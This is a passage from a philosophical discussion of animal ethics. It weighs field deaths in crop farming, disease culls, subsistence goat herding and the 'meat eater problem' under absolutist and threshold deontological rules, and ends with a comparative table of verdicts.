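In 2003 the animal scientist Steven Davis used this fact to argue that people who want to kill as few animals as possible should eat some beef. He estimated that growing crops kills about 15 wild animals per hectare each year, and that grazing cattle on the same area kills half as many. By his figures, using all American cropland for a vegan diet would kill 1.8 billion animals a year, while converting half of it to pasture would kill 1.35 billion.

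Gaverick Matheny pointed out that Davis had compared equal areas of land rather than equal amounts of food. A hectare of crops feeds many more people than a hectare of pasture, so by Matheny's calculation a vegan diet kills about 0.3 wild animals per person each year, compared with 1.5 for a diet based on grass-fed beef.

In 2011 the palaeontologist Mike Archer published a much higher estimate, based on Australia's mouse plagues, when farmers poison huge numbers of mice. He estimated that growing grain kills 55 animals for every 100 kilograms of protein. A person who got 20 kilograms of protein a year this way would be responsible for 11 deaths a year.

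Bob Fischer and Andy Lamey reviewed the evidence in *Field Deaths in Plant Agriculture* (2018). Combining Davis's and Archer's rates gives about 7.3 billion animal deaths a year in the United States, but they think this estimate is too high because it treats Australian mouse plagues as normal, and because some animals that disappear from a field at harvest have only moved to its edges.

They also argue that better data wouldn't settle the total, because it depends on which deaths are the farmer's responsibility. In a British study that Davis used, researchers put radio collars on 33 wood mice. The harvester killed only one of them, but predators ate 17 more after the crop was gone. Counting these deaths raises the death rate from 3% to about 55%. Without the harvest, predators would still have eaten some of those mice, and the owls would have had to find other prey.

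Later work hasn't produced a reliable total. In 2021 Jordan Hampton, Fischer and two colleagues compared 16 kinds of food production and found that all of them harm animals. They counted the kinds of harm, not how many animals suffer or how badly. If insects can suffer, pesticides might matter more than any harm to mice.

An absolutist can try to permit farming by forbidding only intended harm. This rule permits running over mice with a harvester, since the farmer would be glad if they all left first. It doesn't permit poisoning them, because killing the mice is how the farmer protects the grain. The common poisons cause internal bleeding and take days to kill. The rule also permits too much, such as crowding hens together to save money, since the hens' suffering is unintended.

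A rule against using animals better distinguishes egg farms from grain farms, because an egg farmer needs hens, while a grain farmer gains nothing from having mice in the field. The absolutist can therefore consistently forbid egg farms that make hens suffer severely while permitting grain farms. But she still has to decide how many mice a farmer may poison, and for how small a gain. If the field contained lost children instead of mice, nobody would let the farmer start the harvester just because he wasn't using them. So the absolutist has to weigh the harm against the benefit, as a threshold deontologist would, though the two would require different ratios of benefit to harm.

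A very high multiplier also causes problems here. Suppose each mouse would otherwise have lived for three more months, and a month of a mouse's life counts for a hundredth as much as a month of a person's. At Matheny's rate, a multiplier of 50 means that a year's food must be worth about two weeks of human life to justify the deaths, which it obviously is. At Archer's rate, it must be worth more than 16 months, so a threshold deontologist would have to tell people to starve. She could avoid this by using a lower multiplier for mice or for side effects, but a lower multiplier for side effects wouldn't cover poisoning, because those deaths are intended.

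### Culls and subsistence herding

When bird flu reaches a farm, authorities usually kill the whole flock. Most infected chickens would soon die of the disease anyway, so killing them quickly can be for their own good, like putting down a sick dog. Killing healthy flocks nearby is harder to justify. Suppose it makes 100,000 birds suffer and spares a million others the same amount of suffering each. The benefit is then ten times the harm, so a threshold view permits the cull if its multiplier is 5 but not if it is 50, however much a chicken's suffering counts. An absolute rule against using animals doesn't apply, since the authorities gain nothing from the healthy birds being there.

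The benefits of a cull may be smaller than they look, because most of the birds it protects will go to slaughter within weeks or months. Britain killed more than six million animals during the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001. Many of them were healthy, and most adult animals recover from the disease. The government considered vaccinating livestock but never did, partly because it was worried about exports. In justifying the cull, a threshold deontologist shouldn't count suffering that vaccination would have prevented.

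Herders in places too dry or cold for crops have a much better excuse for using animals than people who shop at supermarkets. An absolutist like Regan, who forbids treating animals as resources, seems to have to tell these herders to stop, even if they have nothing else to eat. The absolutist could reply that richer people ought to send them other food, much as Anscombe said that the Allies could have changed the policy that made the atomic bombs look necessary. This is a good point about government policy, but it doesn't help a herder whose food runs out this winter. A narrower absolute rule against causing severe suffering would let the herder keep goats if the goats live and die without much pain.

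A threshold deontologist can usually permit herding if she counts only the goats' suffering. Suppose a herder eats one goat a year, and each goat endures the equivalent of 200 hours of Hurtful pain. If a goat's pain counts for a hundredth as much as a person's, then with a multiplier of 50, the food's benefit must outweigh 100 hours of Hurtful pain for a person, which is much less bad than starving. But the goat might otherwise have lived for five more years. If those years also count for a hundredth as much as a person's, killing the goat must provide at least two and a half years of human life, and its meat provides at most one. With a multiplier of 5, three months would be enough. So a threshold deontologist who wants to let the herder live needs a fairly low multiplier for killing goats, or a very low value for their lives.

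### Saving people who will eat meat

Most people think that someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond has to pull the child out, even if it ruins an expensive suit. Plant (2022), in *The Meat Eater Problem*, argues that this is hard to combine with the belief that factory farming makes it wrong to eat meat, because the child will probably grow up to eat meat. The argument goes like this:

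1. Nobody is required to save a life if doing so is the greater evil. For example, nobody has to rescue a drowning dictator who will go on to torture thousands of people.
2. Each year that an average American lives leads farmers to create about five years of chicken life.
3. An average hour for a factory-farmed chicken may be about as bad as an average hour for a person is good.
4. If so, the person's diet causes about five times as much unhappiness as the person enjoys happiness.
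5. Saving the person is then the greater evil, so it isn't required.

Plant finds the conclusion disturbing and doesn't claim to have shown it is true. The conclusion is also much less plausible in poor countries, where people eat far less meat.

The argument fails if a chicken's experiences count for less than a fifth as much as a person's. Plant knows of no living philosopher who defends such a large discount, but many other people would readily accept one. They could still think it wrong to eat chicken. On the earlier estimates, with a multiplier of 1, the benefit of eating conventional chicken outweighs the suffering only if a chicken's pain counts for less than about 1/1,100 as much as a person's. Anyone whose figure is between 1/1,100 and 1/5 can refuse the chicken and rescue the child, because saving a child's life is a far greater benefit than a slightly better dinner. Plant's problem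 therefore mainly affects people who, like Singer, give equal weight to equal suffering in any species.

The problem is much more serious for deontologists if the rescuer counts as causing the chickens' suffering. If a chicken's experiences count for a tenth as much as a person's, each year of the child's life comes with suffering that cancels out half a year's happiness, so the rescue does more good than harm. But a threshold deontologist with a multiplier of 5 would require two and a half years of happiness to justify causing that much suffering, so she would have to leave the child in the pond. The problem is even worse for a literal absolutist, who could never rescue anybody who might later hurt someone.

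Both therefore need to say that the rescuer only allows the suffering. This seems right, since the child will choose what to eat and farmers will choose how to treat their chickens. Plant considers a related idea from the philosopher Frances Kamm. If a drug could save either five people or a surgeon who would save 100 others, Kamm thinks the 100 should count, but not fully. Plant replies that a small discount for indirect effects, such as 10%, would hardly change the totals. But for a deontologist, other people's choices also help to determine whether the rescuer breaks a constraint. If she doesn't break one, neither an absolute rule nor a multiplier requires her to leave the child.

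This answer solves only part of the problem, because an absolutist who sees no constraint against the rescue still has to decide whether it does more good than harm. If she thinks chickens count as much as people, Plant's argument applies to her as well.

She could save the child and donate to an animal charity. At the earlier price of €1.40 per chicken, making up for the roughly 30 chickens farmers raise per American each year would cost about €40. Plant objects that it would be peculiar if morality didn't allow people to pull someone out of a pond and go home. A consequentialist who accepted the argument would also do better to donate and let the child drown, since the donation doesn't depend on the rescue.

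### Verdicts compared

The table compares four rules. The literal absolute rule forbids causing any suffering, including indirectly. The restricted absolute rule forbids making people or animals suffer severely by using them, and otherwise permits whatever does more good than harm. The high threshold has a multiplier of 50 and the low threshold a multiplier of 5, for people and animals alike. An animal's suffering counts a hundredth as much as a person's, and the animals' lost years of life don't count. Under the last three rules, rescuing the child counts as allowing the later suffering, not causing it.

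| Case | Literal absolute rule | Restricted absolute rule | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinating a baby | Forbid | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Torturing 1 person to spare 20 the same torture | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid | Permit |
| Torturing 1 person to spare 1,000 the same torture | Forbid | Forbid | Permit | Permit |
| Factory-farming chickens for nicer dinners | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
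| The mouse experiment, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a treatment | Forbid | Forbid | Permit | Permit |
| The mouse experiment, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a treatment | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid | Permit |
| Growing crops that people need, at Matheny's death rate | Forbid | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Culling 100,000 healthy birds to spare a million equal suffering | Forbid | Permit | Forbid | Permit |
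| Herding goats where there is no other food | Forbid | Permit if the goats don't suffer severely | Permit | Permit |
| Rescuing a child who will eat meat | Forbid | Permit | Permit | Permit |
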